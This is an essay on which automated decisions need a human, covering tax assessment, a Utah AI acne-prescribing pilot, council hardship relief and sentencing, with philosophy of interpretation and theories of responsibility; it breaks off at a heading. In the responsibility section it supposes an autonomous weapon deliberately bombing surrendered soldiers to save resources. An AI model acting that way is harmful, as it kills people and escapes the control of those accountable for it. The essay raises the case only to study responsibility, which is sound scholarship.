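# Which Decisions Need a Human: Interpretation, Liability and Legitimacy in Automated Decisions

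## What the question asks

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions that officials, doctors, judges or other people would otherwise make. Governments and companies now automate decisions about taxes, credit and medical treatment, but many laws reserve particular decisions for a person or require that a person take part. People who defend these requirements tend to give one of three reasons: the decision calls for interpretation, someone must be liable for it, or only a person can make it legitimately. They often present these reasons as facts about the decision itself, but a decision may need a person only because a rule says so, and a legislature could change that rule. Which of these is true may vary from one decision to another, and it greatly affects what a society may hand over to machines.

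### Four decisions

Assessing income tax for an employee with one job and no unusual deductions seems easy to automate, because the employer reports the wages, the law fixes the rates, and the rest is arithmetic. According to the OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), close to 90% of tax administrations already fill in at least part of the personal income tax return before the taxpayer sees it. In Germany, tax offices can even issue some assessments without an official handling the case. The government's answer to a parliamentary question, in the Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), put the share of income tax assessments processed this way at 12.9% in 2022 and 16.7% in 2024. This low share is a poor measure of how hard tax law is to automate, since almost a fifth of income tax returns in 2024 were not filed electronically. German tax offices also use software to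 pick out risky returns. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains that an official must check those by hand.

A prescription for a common acne medicine is a less obvious candidate. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began offering software-written prescriptions in Utah. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, and the software scores the acne from clear to severe, selects a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It can prescribe only eight creams and gels, the likely side effects are redness, dryness or peeling, and doctors can compare its choices with their own. But the software is diagnosing a patient whom no clinician has examined. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that AI tools should not practise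 medicine on their own.

The third case is difficult because of the phrase "exceptional hardship". English councils can reduce council tax, the local property tax, for residents who meet that description. North Tyneside Council's *Exceptional hardship policy* states that the phrase has no definition. Portsmouth City Council explains it as hardship beyond what a person would normally suffer, which is also vague. The amount is open as well. Under Luton Borough Council's *Council Tax Exceptional Hardship Scheme 2026 2027* (2026), officers may take anything from 0% to 100% off the bill. A machine could compare a claimant's income and rent with everyone else's, and might do so more consistently than officers would. But those figures don't determine whether a broken boiler, a sick parent and a month of missed shifts together amount to *exceptional* hardship.

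A prison sentence looks the least suitable of the four for automation. It takes years from someone's life that no appeal can return, and publicly condemns the offender. Software can still inform the decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the kinds of human involvement in AI systems, gives the example of a judge who receives a computed estimate of how likely the defendant is to reoffend. The judge weighs the score alongside legal reasoning and impressions of the case, and must still choose the sentence.

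### Tasks, decisions and legal acts

People who speak of automating "the assessment" or "the sentence" conflate a task, a decision and a legal act. A task is a piece of work, such as computing a sum, sorting files or drafting a letter. A decision settles what to do. A legal act is a decision that changes someone's rights or duties.

The tax case shows that legal force has little to do with the difficulty of the work. An employee who runs last year's wages through a tax calculator at home has performed a task. When the tax office does the same arithmetic and sends out the same figure in an assessment notice, German law gives the figure legal force, and the employee must pay it or appeal. Legal 500's *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025) notes that automated assessments in Germany are administrative acts with full legal effect.

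In the acne case, scoring a photograph is a task, while choosing a medicine is a decision. The prescription is also a legal act, because it permits a pharmacist to supply a drug the patient could not otherwise buy. If the software had recommended an over-the-counter cream, it would still have chosen the treatment, but without changing anyone's rights.

The line between a task and a decision is less clear than these examples suggest. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. This makes sense, because if a bank always follows the score, the outcome is settled before anyone at the bank looks at the file. So someone who argues that sentencing needs a judge can still let machines do the related clerical and statistical work, but only if none of that work determines the sentence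 in practice.

### Interpretation, liability and legitimacy

A decision is interpretive if the governing rule does not settle the case and the decider must work out what the rule means or requires there. Many hard judgements are not interpretive. Grading acne from a photograph, for example, may be difficult because the skin is hard to assess, not because the meaning of a rule is unclear. Interpretation also differs from discretion, which is legal freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes. A Luton officer uses interpretation to work out whether the hardship is exceptional, then discretion to choose a percentage.

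Liability means being legally bound to pay compensation or face a sanction for a decision or its effects. It is narrower than answerability. Someone is answerable for a decision if it is appropriate to demand that they explain and justify it, and to blame them if it was wrong. A decision is legitimate if it rightfully binds the people subject to it. People can be wrong about whether a decision is legitimate, so a survey of public trust cannot measure legitimacy directly.

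These features don't always occur together in the four cases. The acne prescription raises almost no issue except liability. It doesn't bind patients, who can throw it away, and the treatment protocol leaves little to interpret. But a wrong prescription can injure someone, and most of Utah's legal precautions deal with that risk. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that every prescription is issued under a human physician's licence, that patients keep their right to sue for malpractice, and that the company must insure itself or set money aside before it enrols anyone.

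In the simple tax assessment, the issue is legitimacy. The employee must pay even if they disagree, so it matters what entitles the tax office to demand the money, even though no one had to interpret a rule. The prison sentence raises the same issue far more sharply, but it involves almost no personal liability, because judges in common-law countries are generally immune from claims for damages over judicial acts. The judge is still answerable, since they normally give reasons for the sentence and a higher court can overturn it.

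The hardship claim is the clearest case of interpretation, though not a pure one. English law gives no general right to damages for a mistaken administrative decision, so a claimant who successfully challenges a refusal can usually expect a new decision but not compensation. Until then, the refusal still binds the claimant. Interpretation would be the only issue if someone outside the council, such as a neighbour, read the policy and gave an opinion on whether the claimant qualifies.

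None of the three reasons can therefore justify every requirement of human involvement by itself. For example, the fact that nobody could sue a machine is a weak argument against letting it pass sentence, because people ordinarily can't sue a judge either.

### What "by its nature" can mean

The claim that a decision needs a person "by its nature" has three versions, which vary in strength with how essential the relevant feature is to the decision.

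An *intrinsic* feature is one that a decision has under any institutions. A plausible example is the comparison that the hardship rule requires. Anyone who applies the words "exceptional hardship", in any legal system, must compare the case with some idea of ordinary hardship. This does not show that a person must make the comparison, which would need the further premise that machines cannot make it, or cannot make it properly. The requirement also depends on the lawmaker's choice of words. In 1986 a British minister, answering a question in Parliament about an "exceptional hardship" exemption in an earlier benefit scheme, said that officials had no hard and fast rules for it and had to consider each claimant's circumstances. Hansard's *Board and lodging* records the minister's reason, which was that any other approach would be inconsistent with the legal basis of the discretion. That discretion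 came from the regulations, which could have set an income threshold instead. Whether any drafting could remove the need for interpretation altogether is a separate question, which depends on what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called open texture, the unavoidable uncertainty about how general words apply to borderline cases.

A *practice-dependent* feature is one that a decision must have to count as part of a given practice. If a state confines someone for thirty days because they have a dangerous infection, this is quarantine. It is punishment only if the state confines them for an offence. A government that confined people regardless of whether they had committed offences would no longer be punishing them. Some philosophers think that punishment requires judgement by a fellow human being in the same way. That claim is much more contentious than the link to an offence, and it needs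 its own argument.

A feature of a decision is *conventional* if a rule assigns it and the practice would survive a different rule. Utah normally requires a licensed human prescriber but waived that requirement for the acne pilot, and pharmacists went on filling prescriptions. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, had earlier said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that doctors regard the lines of who does what in medicine as close to sacred, while the department that houses his office "draws and redraws those lines all the time". The pilot is good evidence that prescribing can survive without a person writing each prescription, but it didn't test prescribing without a responsible person, because every prescription was still issued under a physician's name and licence.

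The three grades have different consequences for reform. A legislature cannot abolish an intrinsic feature, and it can abolish a practice-dependent one only by giving up the practice. It can change a conventional feature by ordinary amendment, and the only issue is whether the change would be wise. Changing a convention might be very unwise, as with the side of the road people drive on.

### Kinds of human participation

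If a decision needs a person, the next question is what the person must do. Baum and Laux classify human participation by its causal role in the decision. It is *constitutive* if the process cannot produce a decision without it, which engineers call a human "in the loop". It is *corrective* if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them, which engineers call a human "on the loop". They compare the constitutive participant to a gate and the corrective one to a switch.

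Requiring a person's approval is different from giving that person a veto, though the two can look almost alike in an office where someone sits at a screen and reads the machine's proposals. If a physician who must approve each prescription is off sick, no prescriptions reach the pharmacy, whereas if the physician only has an hour to veto each one, they all go out when the hour ends. An influential scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, places these arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to object and then acts. On the scale this is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that it is a change in kind. At level 5 the person is a necessary cause of every decision, and at level 6 only of those in which the person steps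 in.

Someone other than an official can hold a veto. The OECD reports that some tax administrations now complete the whole return themselves and treat the taxpayer's silence after a certain period as agreement. That period is a veto window, and the veto belongs to the taxpayer, who has to pay.

Corrective participation can also come after a decision has taken effect. In *later review*, a person goes through past decisions, for example in daily logs or weekly audits, and adjusts the system for the future. If a person instead checks a week's decisions in one batch before releasing them, Baum and Laux class this with the veto, because the person can still step in before anything takes effect. Their account of later review fits software better than it fits law, where a reviewer can often reopen the individual case. A German tax office, for instance, can issue a notice subject to later review,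 and the case then stays open for an audit, according to a briefing from the Bundestag's research service.

Finally, a person can *set limits in advance* on what the system may do. These limits shape every decision, though the person takes no part in any particular one. Setting them counts as participation, and not just design, only if they can be revised in light of how the system behaves.

Utah's acne pilot combines most of these forms. The state and the company agreed on limits at the start: a fixed list of medicines, and automatic stops for minors, pregnant patients and severe cases, among others. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. If the software agrees with the physicians at least 95% of the time and misses none of the stops, the company can apply to move to weekly review of prescriptions already issued, and after that to monthly checks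 of at least a tenth of them. A severe adverse event restores full physician review. The pilot thus moves from a gate straight to later review, with no stage in which a prescription goes out unless a physician vetoes it.

How one classifies a person's role depends on which steps one counts as part of the process. A judge who is given a risk score is a gate for the sentence, because there is no sentence until the judge imposes one, but may have no part in producing the score.

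Baum and Laux argue that a person whose approval is required for every decision may still oversee nothing, if they simply click "approve" each time. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process, and in a position to intervene in it, so as to reduce its risks substantially. On their view, a good corrective arrangement may protect people better than a perfunctory approval. That is plausible, but how often approval becomes perfunctory is an empirical question that their definitions cannot settle. The taxonomy also does not specify which kind of human participation a given decision needs, if any.

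There are five competing views on which decisions need a human. The first is that interpretive decisions do, because applying general rules to particular cases takes a kind of judgement that no further rules can replace. The second is that some decisions need someone whom the people affected can fittingly blame and hold to account, and that a machine cannot fill this role. The third is that certain decisions are rightfully binding only when a person makes them, however good a machine's answer might be. The fourth, held by conventionalists, is that the law assigns these roles to people and could assign them differently. The fifth is that only the quality of the decision matters, so a person should take part only where this makes decisions better.

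## The view that interpretation cannot be reduced to rules

Some hold that interpretive decisions need a person because applying any rule, legal or not, takes judgement that no further rule can replace. If this is right and computers only follow rules, a council could never let a computer decide a claim of "exceptional hardship", however good the software became. Most of the dispute is over whether computers only follow rules and what else judging might require.

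### Kant's regress

Immanuel Kant set out the argument in 1781 in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He separates understanding, the ability to grasp rules, from judgement, the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. He writes that a physician, a judge or a ruler may know the rules of the field well enough to teach them and still misapply them.

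Suppose someone writes instructions to help such a judge apply a rule. The instructions must state in general terms which cases fall under the rule, so they are themselves a rule, and the judge must then tell whether the case falls under them. Further instructions would have the same problem. If applying a rule always required another rule, the judge would never reach a decision. Judges do reach decisions, so at some point they must rely on judgement alone.

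Rules for hardship claims also need interpretation. A council might tell its officers that hardship is exceptional when a household cannot afford essentials. An officer must then decide whether a phone is essential for someone whose employer offers shifts by text message. The council can add phones to a list of essentials, but an officer may then have to decide whether that includes an expensive contract that runs until March. Each addition settles some claims but adds new words that someone has to apply.

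Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that can be practised but not taught. He thought examples sharpen it, and compared them to the frames in which small children learned to walk. He made exceptions for mathematics and his own theory of the most basic concepts, where he thought one could specify in advance what a concept applies to, but these exceptions do not cover law.

### Wittgenstein on following a rule

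Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar problem about arithmetic, where it seems least likely to arise. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a pupil who has learned to continue number series and passed tests on numbers up to 1000. The teacher asks the pupil to go on adding 2 beyond 1000, and the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil sincerely replies that the series is continuing in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they also fit the order as the pupil understands it, which is to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. Any further explanation would use more words, which the pupil could also interpret in an unexpected way.

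If every rule needed an interpretation before anyone could follow it, any action could count as following the rule on one interpretation and breaking it on another. Wittgenstein rejects that assumption. People follow a signpost without interpreting it because they have been trained to and because there is a settled custom of using signposts. *The Paradox in PU § 201* reads him as attacking the idea that understanding always requires an act of interpretation. He would reserve the word "interpretation" for replacing one wording of a rule with another.

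Kant and Wittgenstein thus agree that rules cannot fully determine how they are applied, but Kant thinks applying them depends on an individual's natural talent, while Wittgenstein thinks it depends on training in a shared practice. Training seems more like something a machine could also have, since the talent might be one that only people are born with.

The example of the pupil also makes it hard to use the regress to pick out the decisions that need a person. The regress applies to adding 2 as much as to assessing hardship, yet pocket calculators add 2 reliably and nobody wants a person to approve each sum. One possible reply is that a calculator doesn't follow a rule, because its parts just move and people treat the movements as addition. Wittgenstein gives this some support when he points out that the parts of a real machine can bend, break or melt, so its actual behaviour cannot be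 what makes a sum correct. But an employee's tax bill is correct if the figure is right, whether or not the calculator "really" adds.

### Vehicles in the park

The argument needs to explain why a rule about hardship is harder to apply than a rule for addition. Hart approached this question in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) through an imaginary rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. He developed the example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

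A motor car is a clear case under Hart's rule against vehicles in the park, so an attendant can turn one away without having to interpret the rule. Hart says such cases are clear because they keep recurring in similar contexts and people agree on how to classify them.

Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. It has wheels and a motor, but it is small and slow. When the legislators banned vehicles, they decided that peace and quiet in the park was worth excluding cars, buses and motorcycles. They had not thought of toy cars, so they never decided whether some of that peace should give way to children's play, and the attendant has no answer of theirs to look up.

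A bicycle, which Hart also lists as doubtful, is difficult for another reason. The legislators certainly knew about bicycles, but a bicycle carries an adult at some speed without an engine. Whether it belongs with cars therefore depends on the rule's purpose, which the word "vehicle" does not specify. Bicycles seem harmless if the purpose is quiet, but a bicycle may be worse than the toy car if the purpose is safety.

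Lawyers have principles for interpreting statutes, but Hart notes that these are also general rules that need interpreting, which leads to the regress Kant described. Hart adds that the regress causes more trouble in some cases than in others because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances and do not fully know what they want until an unforeseen case makes them choose. He writes that we are in this position "because we are men, not gods". If the world had a finite number of features and lawmakers knew every way those features could combine, they could settle all cases in advance and the law could be applied mechanically.

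Better drafting can therefore reduce the need for interpretation. If a legislature defined a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, few doubts would remain, but the definition would shut out the toy car and an electric wheelchair, whether or not anyone wanted that. Hart describes this as settling questions in the dark. He thinks fixed rules work well where few circumstances could change people's minds, as with the rule against killing. He thinks lawmakers do better to set a vague standard and leave the weighing for later where circumstances matter in many unpredictable ways, as with taking reasonable care. On this account, it makes sense to tax wages by a fixed rule and relieve hardship by a vague standard.

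Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, objected in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that even the clear cases are less clear than they look. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, retells Fuller's counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's hard to believe that a rule banning vehicles from the park forbids the memorial. According to Schauer, Fuller concluded that the language of a rule never determines a legal outcome by itself.

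Hart's later version is a partial answer because it ties plain cases to familiar contexts, and trucks on pedestals are not familiar. But someone still has to notice that the context is unusual. This matters for automation even in easy areas of law. Tax software may handle every ordinary return correctly and still get an unusual one wrong if it cannot detect that it is unusual.

### Choosing an answer or finding one

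Hart holds that a judge deciding whether the rule covers the toy car has to make a choice. The choice need not be arbitrary, since the judge asks whether the toy resembles a motor car closely enough in the relevant respects, and can defend the answer. But the law leaves more than one answer open, and another judge could lawfully choose differently, so interpretation at the edges of a rule is very like discretion.

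Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, thought that the judge still has an answer to find. In *Natural Law Revisited*, Dworkin (1982) compares judges to novelists who take turns writing the chapters of a book. A novelist who receives the opening chapters of *A Christmas Carol* has to decide whether Scrooge is wicked by nature or a good man corrupted by capitalist society. The novelist should choose the reading that fits the earlier chapters or, if both fit, the one that makes the better book. Judges should likewise look for a reading that fits past statutes and decisions and shows them in the best light by the standards of political morality.

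Dworkin gives the example of a careless driver who injures a pedestrian while a relative looks on, where no court has yet decided whether the relative can claim for emotional harm. Dworkin thinks the judge should ask whether the best justification of the existing law includes a principle that gives relatives this right, and if so, whether it covers only those at the scene. The judge's own moral views affect the answer, but within limits. A judge who believes in strong consumers' rights cannot claim to find them in a long, unbroken line of rulings for the makers of defective products. Only a mythical judge, whom Dworkin names Hercules, could justify a whole legal system this way, so real judges work on the parts that seem relevant.

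A machine would have to do very different things to satisfy these two accounts. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) imagines a deliberately crude machine that picks at random among the readings the parties propose, searches past cases for statements that support its pick, and presents them as an argument. If it finds no support, it tries another reading. MacIntosh thinks the results could pass for perfectly tolerable law, because legal materials often support several readings equally well.

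If Hart is right, the machine's answers might all be lawful, but it would not weigh the peace of the park against the children's pleasure, as Hart expects a judge to do here. On Dworkin's view the failure is more basic, because the machine doesn't search for the best answer and could reach it only by luck.

Hart also remarked that someone must take responsibility for deciding that a word covers a case. That could be a reason to want a person to decide even if a machine chose as well as any judge, but it concerns responsibility and would apply to easy cases too.

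### Weizenbaum and Cantwell Smith on computers

Krištofík (2024), in *Indeterminacy of Legal Language as a Guide Towards Ideally Algorithmisable Areas*, recalls an interview with John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence. McCarthy answered "Nothing" when asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, took the other side in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes get them right. But he argues that they should not have these tasks, because they would always decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Just Tech's summary of the book connects this argument to his distinction between deciding, which is a programmable computation,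 and choosing, which comes from judgement, which can take in emotion and other non-mathematical factors.

Weizenbaum's objection is harder to refute than a prediction that computers will make mistakes, because it would still apply however accurate they became. But he combines a permanent claim with a temporary one. He writes that the bases of computers' decisions are "always and necessarily" unacceptable, yet in the same passage he relies on the fact that nobody *now* has a way of making computers wise. That reason would no longer hold if someone found a way. He also needs to explain what is wrong with the bases. He compares computers to sophisticated coin-flippers, and a coin flip is a terrible basis for a diagnosis because it ignores the patient. A system that considered the patient's history and symptoms would not have that fault, though it might have others.

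In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith draws a more precise distinction, between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is the calculation at which computers excel. Judgement is dispassionate, deliberative thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action, and that suits the situation. He counts programs that learn from data as reckoning, along with older programs that follow explicit rules. He held in 2019 that nothing in AI as then conceived came close to judgement, and *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes him as saying the same of every proposal then on offer for the next generation of AI. According to Philosophy Now's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he saw the barrier as the way algorithms engage with the world, not a lack of computing power.

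Smith wrote before the current language models, so his view of what AI systems could do is weak evidence now. His definition of judgement is less vulnerable to later advances in AI because it isn't about performance. By that definition, a system that wrote excellent legal opinions would still only be reckoning if it had no commitment to anything. Good performance therefore can't refute the distinction between reckoning and judgement, but this also makes it harder to see why applying a rule correctly should require judgement in Smith's sense.

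### From "no rule" to "no machine"

The regress argument shows that no rule determines how it should itself be applied. The conclusion that no machine can apply a vague rule requires the further premise that machines can do only what explicit rules specify.

The regress applies to people too, which is a problem for this conclusion regardless of how machines work. No judge has a final set of rules for applying all the others, and if applying rules required one, nobody could apply any. Something ends the regress for people, whether Kant's talent or Wittgenstein's training, and the question is whether a machine could have it, or something else that works as well.

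The added premise fits software with hand-written rules well. If a programmer defines hardship as an income below a certain figure, the program will fail in cases the programmer did not foresee, just as Hart said of legislators. But many systems now learn from examples instead. *Algorithms and adjudication* (Lucy, 2023) explains the process with a network that learns to recognise cats without being given a definition of a cat. The network receives many images as numbers, passes them through layers of connected units, multiplies them by a weight at each connection, and estimates how likely each image is to show a cat. When the estimate is wrong, an algorithm works backwards through the layers, estimates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. After enough rounds, the network can recognise cats it has never seen.

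Each step follows a rule about multiplication or error, but none of these rules defines a cat. Likewise, the cells in a judge's brain obey physical laws, none of which defines "exceptional". This kind of learning looks rather like the sharpening of judgement by examples that Kant described. MacIntosh suggests that machines could acquire moral skill in the same way, by copying people's unsystematic moral reactions, even if nobody can write down a procedure for what people do.

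Wittgenstein's pupil passed every test up to 1000 and then did something nobody expected. A system that has matched a council's officers on ten thousand past claims might also decide the next one unexpectedly, because the past claims are consistent with more than one way of deciding it. Human trainees could surprise their teachers too, but mostly they don't, and Wittgenstein's explanation is that people share ways of reacting to training. Whether machines that learn from human writing share enough of these reactions is an empirical question, which researchers have begun to test by having language models decide legal cases.

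Past examples also help less with cases like the toy car, where people have not yet agreed on an answer. Defenders of the view need to identify something a person brings to such cases that a trained machine lacks.

### A stake in the outcome

One possible difference between a person and a machine is that the person cares how things turn out. MacIntosh argues for automating law as far as possible, but concedes that a machine could take a full part in law and morality only if it could set its own goals and be emotionally invested in reaching them. Law and morality regulate what people may do in pursuit of goals that matter to them. A machine that had never wanted anything might record that a claimant's boiler is broken without understanding why a cold house in January is bad.

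However, legal systems take care to find judges who have no stake in the case. A judge who owns shares in the defendant company, for example, should not hear the claim. So the stake has to be a concern for getting the decision right, and it's not clear that a correct decision requires even this. A bored officer may still read the file properly and grant the right reduction.

Officers who care may plausibly make fewer mistakes, but that would be a finding about reliability, and one would have to compare them with the machine to know whether it supports keeping them. Or perhaps claimants are owed a decision by someone who can care about them. This objection is about how the council treats claimants, and it would hold even if the policy were perfectly clear. The philosopher John Tasioulas and others have developed objections of this kind, which concern legitimacy more than interpretation.

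### Law as moral judgement

The other candidate is moral judgement, and Dworkin's theory supports this version of the argument more strongly than Hart's does. If a judge can find out what the law requires only by asking which reading is morally best, a system that cannot make moral judgements cannot fully interpret the law.

Davis (2018), in *Law Without Mind*, imagines a program, named Hercules after Dworkin's judge, that predicts legal outcomes better than the best lawyers. Davis thinks people would still need lawyers. A prediction is enough for someone who only wants to avoid being sued, but someone who feels morally bound to obey the law wants to know what it requires. The program can only list the possible readings with the odds of each, and choosing among them may take moral judgement.

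Lucy describes a study of the European Court of Human Rights in which a program predicted outcomes with an average accuracy of 79%, using groups of up to four words that occurred often in the text of the cases. However accurate such a program became, a judge could not simply defer to it, because the judge has to decide who *should* win and the program only predicts what judges will probably do. If all judges relied on the program, there would also be no independent rulings for it to predict.

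This is a strong objection to replacing judges with predictions. It has less force against a system that compares possible readings, weighs the considerations for each and gives reasons for its choice. Davis accepts that the argument supports a role for people only until machines can make moral judgements as well.

Krištofík wants a limit on automation that does not depend on the state of technology, and argues that lawmakers often choose indeterminate words on purpose because they want someone to make a value judgement in each case. On this argument, such decisions are unsuitable for automation even if a program could cope with the vagueness. German law draws a similar line by barring full automation where an official has discretion. But the purpose of a phrase like "exceptional hardship" shows only that lawmakers wanted values weighed case by case. It does not show whether they wanted a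 person to do the weighing, and lawmakers who wrote before there was any alternative had no reason to consider that question.

### What is fixed and what is not

Applying a rule always requires some interpretation, though lawmakers largely control how much. Neither fact implies anything about who must do the interpreting.

The most promising argument for requiring a human is a practice-dependent one, and Lucy comes close to making it. Lucy argues that the enthusiasts for algorithmic judging would end adjudication rather than improve it, because they promise certain and determinate answers in hard cases, where judges have always had to exercise judgement. That seems right about a system built on the assumption that there is nothing to judge, but less obviously right about one that weighed the possible readings and gave reasons for its choice. To exclude the second system, one would have to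 show that adjudication needs a human judge in the way that punishment needs an offence. The regress cannot show this, because it arises equally whether people or machines apply the rules.

A council that replaced "exceptional hardship" with a fixed income formula would have changed its rule, and claimants with unusual troubles could reasonably complain that nobody was considering them. If the council instead kept the phrase and used a system trained on its officers' decisions to apply it to new claims, the argument from interpretation would not be enough to condemn the system. A claimant refused by the system might still object that they have nobody to blame.

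## The view that some decisions need a person who can answer for them

When a machine wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant may want someone to explain the mistake and accept the blame, as well as a corrected decision. For this reason, some people think certain decisions need a person, however well machines can apply the rules.

### The IBM line

The best-known statement of this view, from a photographed page, is that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision.

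People usually attribute the page to IBM in 1979, but the evidence is weak. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a Twitter post from February 2017. The person who posted it said that it came from internal IBM training, and later that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched for it several times and found nothing, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, credits the line to a training manual without giving a source. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes the page as a presentation slide. The page is probably genuine, because text showing through from another sheet gives the computer's accountability as "none whatsoever". But nobody has established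 who wrote it or whether it was ever company policy.

The line's conclusion follows only if we add the premise that whoever makes a management decision must be accountable for it. The weaker premise that *someone* must be accountable is not enough, because a manager who hands decisions to a computer could answer for the results, as managers do for the work of junior staff. Defenders of the line can therefore argue either that nobody else can fairly answer for a machine's decision, or that whoever answers for a decision must also be the one who makes it.

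### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and some of them fit machines. Hart distinguished four with a story about a sea captain who gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses his ship. Johnson quotes and explains the story in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*.

As captain, he had a duty to keep the passengers safe, which is *role responsibility*. He insisted that winter storms were responsible for the loss. This is *causal responsibility*, which both storms and people can have. The courts found him responsible in the sense that he had to accept punishment and pay damages, which is *liability responsibility*. His doctors thought he was responsible for his actions because he was sane. This is *capacity responsibility*, the ability to understand and control what one does.

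If Utah's acne software chooses the wrong cream, it is causally responsible for the rash, as a storm can be for a shipwreck, but someone else can be liable. Johnson notes that under strict liability a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

According to Johnson, someone is typically blameworthy only if they had the relevant capacity, failed to do what they were supposed to do, and caused harm by failing. A bank's night guard who forgets to check a door is to blame when a burglar walks in. A faulty electronic lock could let in the same burglar, but it would make no sense to resent the lock or ask it for an explanation. A machine can therefore cause harm without being answerable for it. Whether a machine could ever be answerable is less certain, because that depends on whether one could come to understand and control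 its conduct as a sane adult does.

### The responsibility gap

Usually a person can be blamed when a machine causes harm. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down their house, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that responsibility depends on control, because it is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. Operators learn from the manual how a machine will behave, so control and responsibility pass to them from the manufacturer.

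Matthias argues that when a machine learns from experience, its actions can fall outside anyone's control to such an extent that nobody is responsible for them. He calls such cases the responsibility gap. In his example, a Mars vehicle films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses the records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer chose a sensible learning method and implemented it correctly, but the route depended on what the vehicle had learned on Mars.

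These errors can occur without any defect in the system. A lift system that learns by trial and error has to try things that may fail, so it might strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour even though nobody did anything wrong. Adding a human checker often doesn't solve the problem. Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for rural areas that have no senior pathologist. The program would be unnecessary if a pathologist were there to check every diagnosis.

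But Matthias moves too quickly from unpredictable behaviour to a lack of control. He sets aside statistical knowledge because it gives no guarantee against errors, but people are often responsible for risks they can only estimate. A hospital director who installs the cancer program knowing how often it raises false alarms has chosen to expose patients to them, and patients can fairly ask why. The director did not choose the false alarm that frightened a particular patient. So any responsibility gap concerns the individual error, not the decision to risk such errors.

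Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer robots* that this gap is intolerable in war. In his example, an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

Sparrow finds nobody who could answer for the weapon's choices as a pilot would. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and they could not predict what the weapon would choose after it had learned from experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Commanding officers answer for inaccurate artillery fire, but this weapon selects its own targets, and Sparrow thinks that the more it really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Punishing the machine would require it to suffer in a way that people found morally compelling, and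 destroying it or fining it would not achieve that.

Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He says that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He gives a better reason for wanting an answerable person than the IBM page does, because he explains what the victims are owed.

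The case against blaming the officer is weaker. An officer who sends out a weapon that chooses its own targets knowingly accepts the risk of a massacre, even without ordering one. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call a "blank check". The relatives would then know who had accepted responsibility, but they might not learn why the weapon fired, because that person may not know. Agreeing to take the blame also doesn't by itself make someone deserve it.

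### The retribution gap

Whether a responsibility gap can be filled depends on whether people want compensation or punishment. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, points out that strict liability or insurance funds could compensate victims even when nobody was at fault. Punishment is harder to provide. Retributivists hold that people should be punished because they deserve it and in proportion to their wrongdoing, and Danaher takes this to require at least gross negligence. He predicts that as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish, but neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it. He calls this mismatch the retribution gap.

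Some evidence supports the prediction. Danaher cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms even when doing so left them worse off, and others in which they matched the punishment to how blameworthy the offender was. But a strong desire to punish doesn't show that punishment is justified. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues against retributive intuitions, and if it is right, people would do better to give up the desire than to find someone to punish.

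Even for a retributivist, the gap is a poor reason to add a person to an automated decision. Punishing that person would be fair only if they had real control over the outcome, and an official without that control would be a scapegoat.

### Critics of the gap

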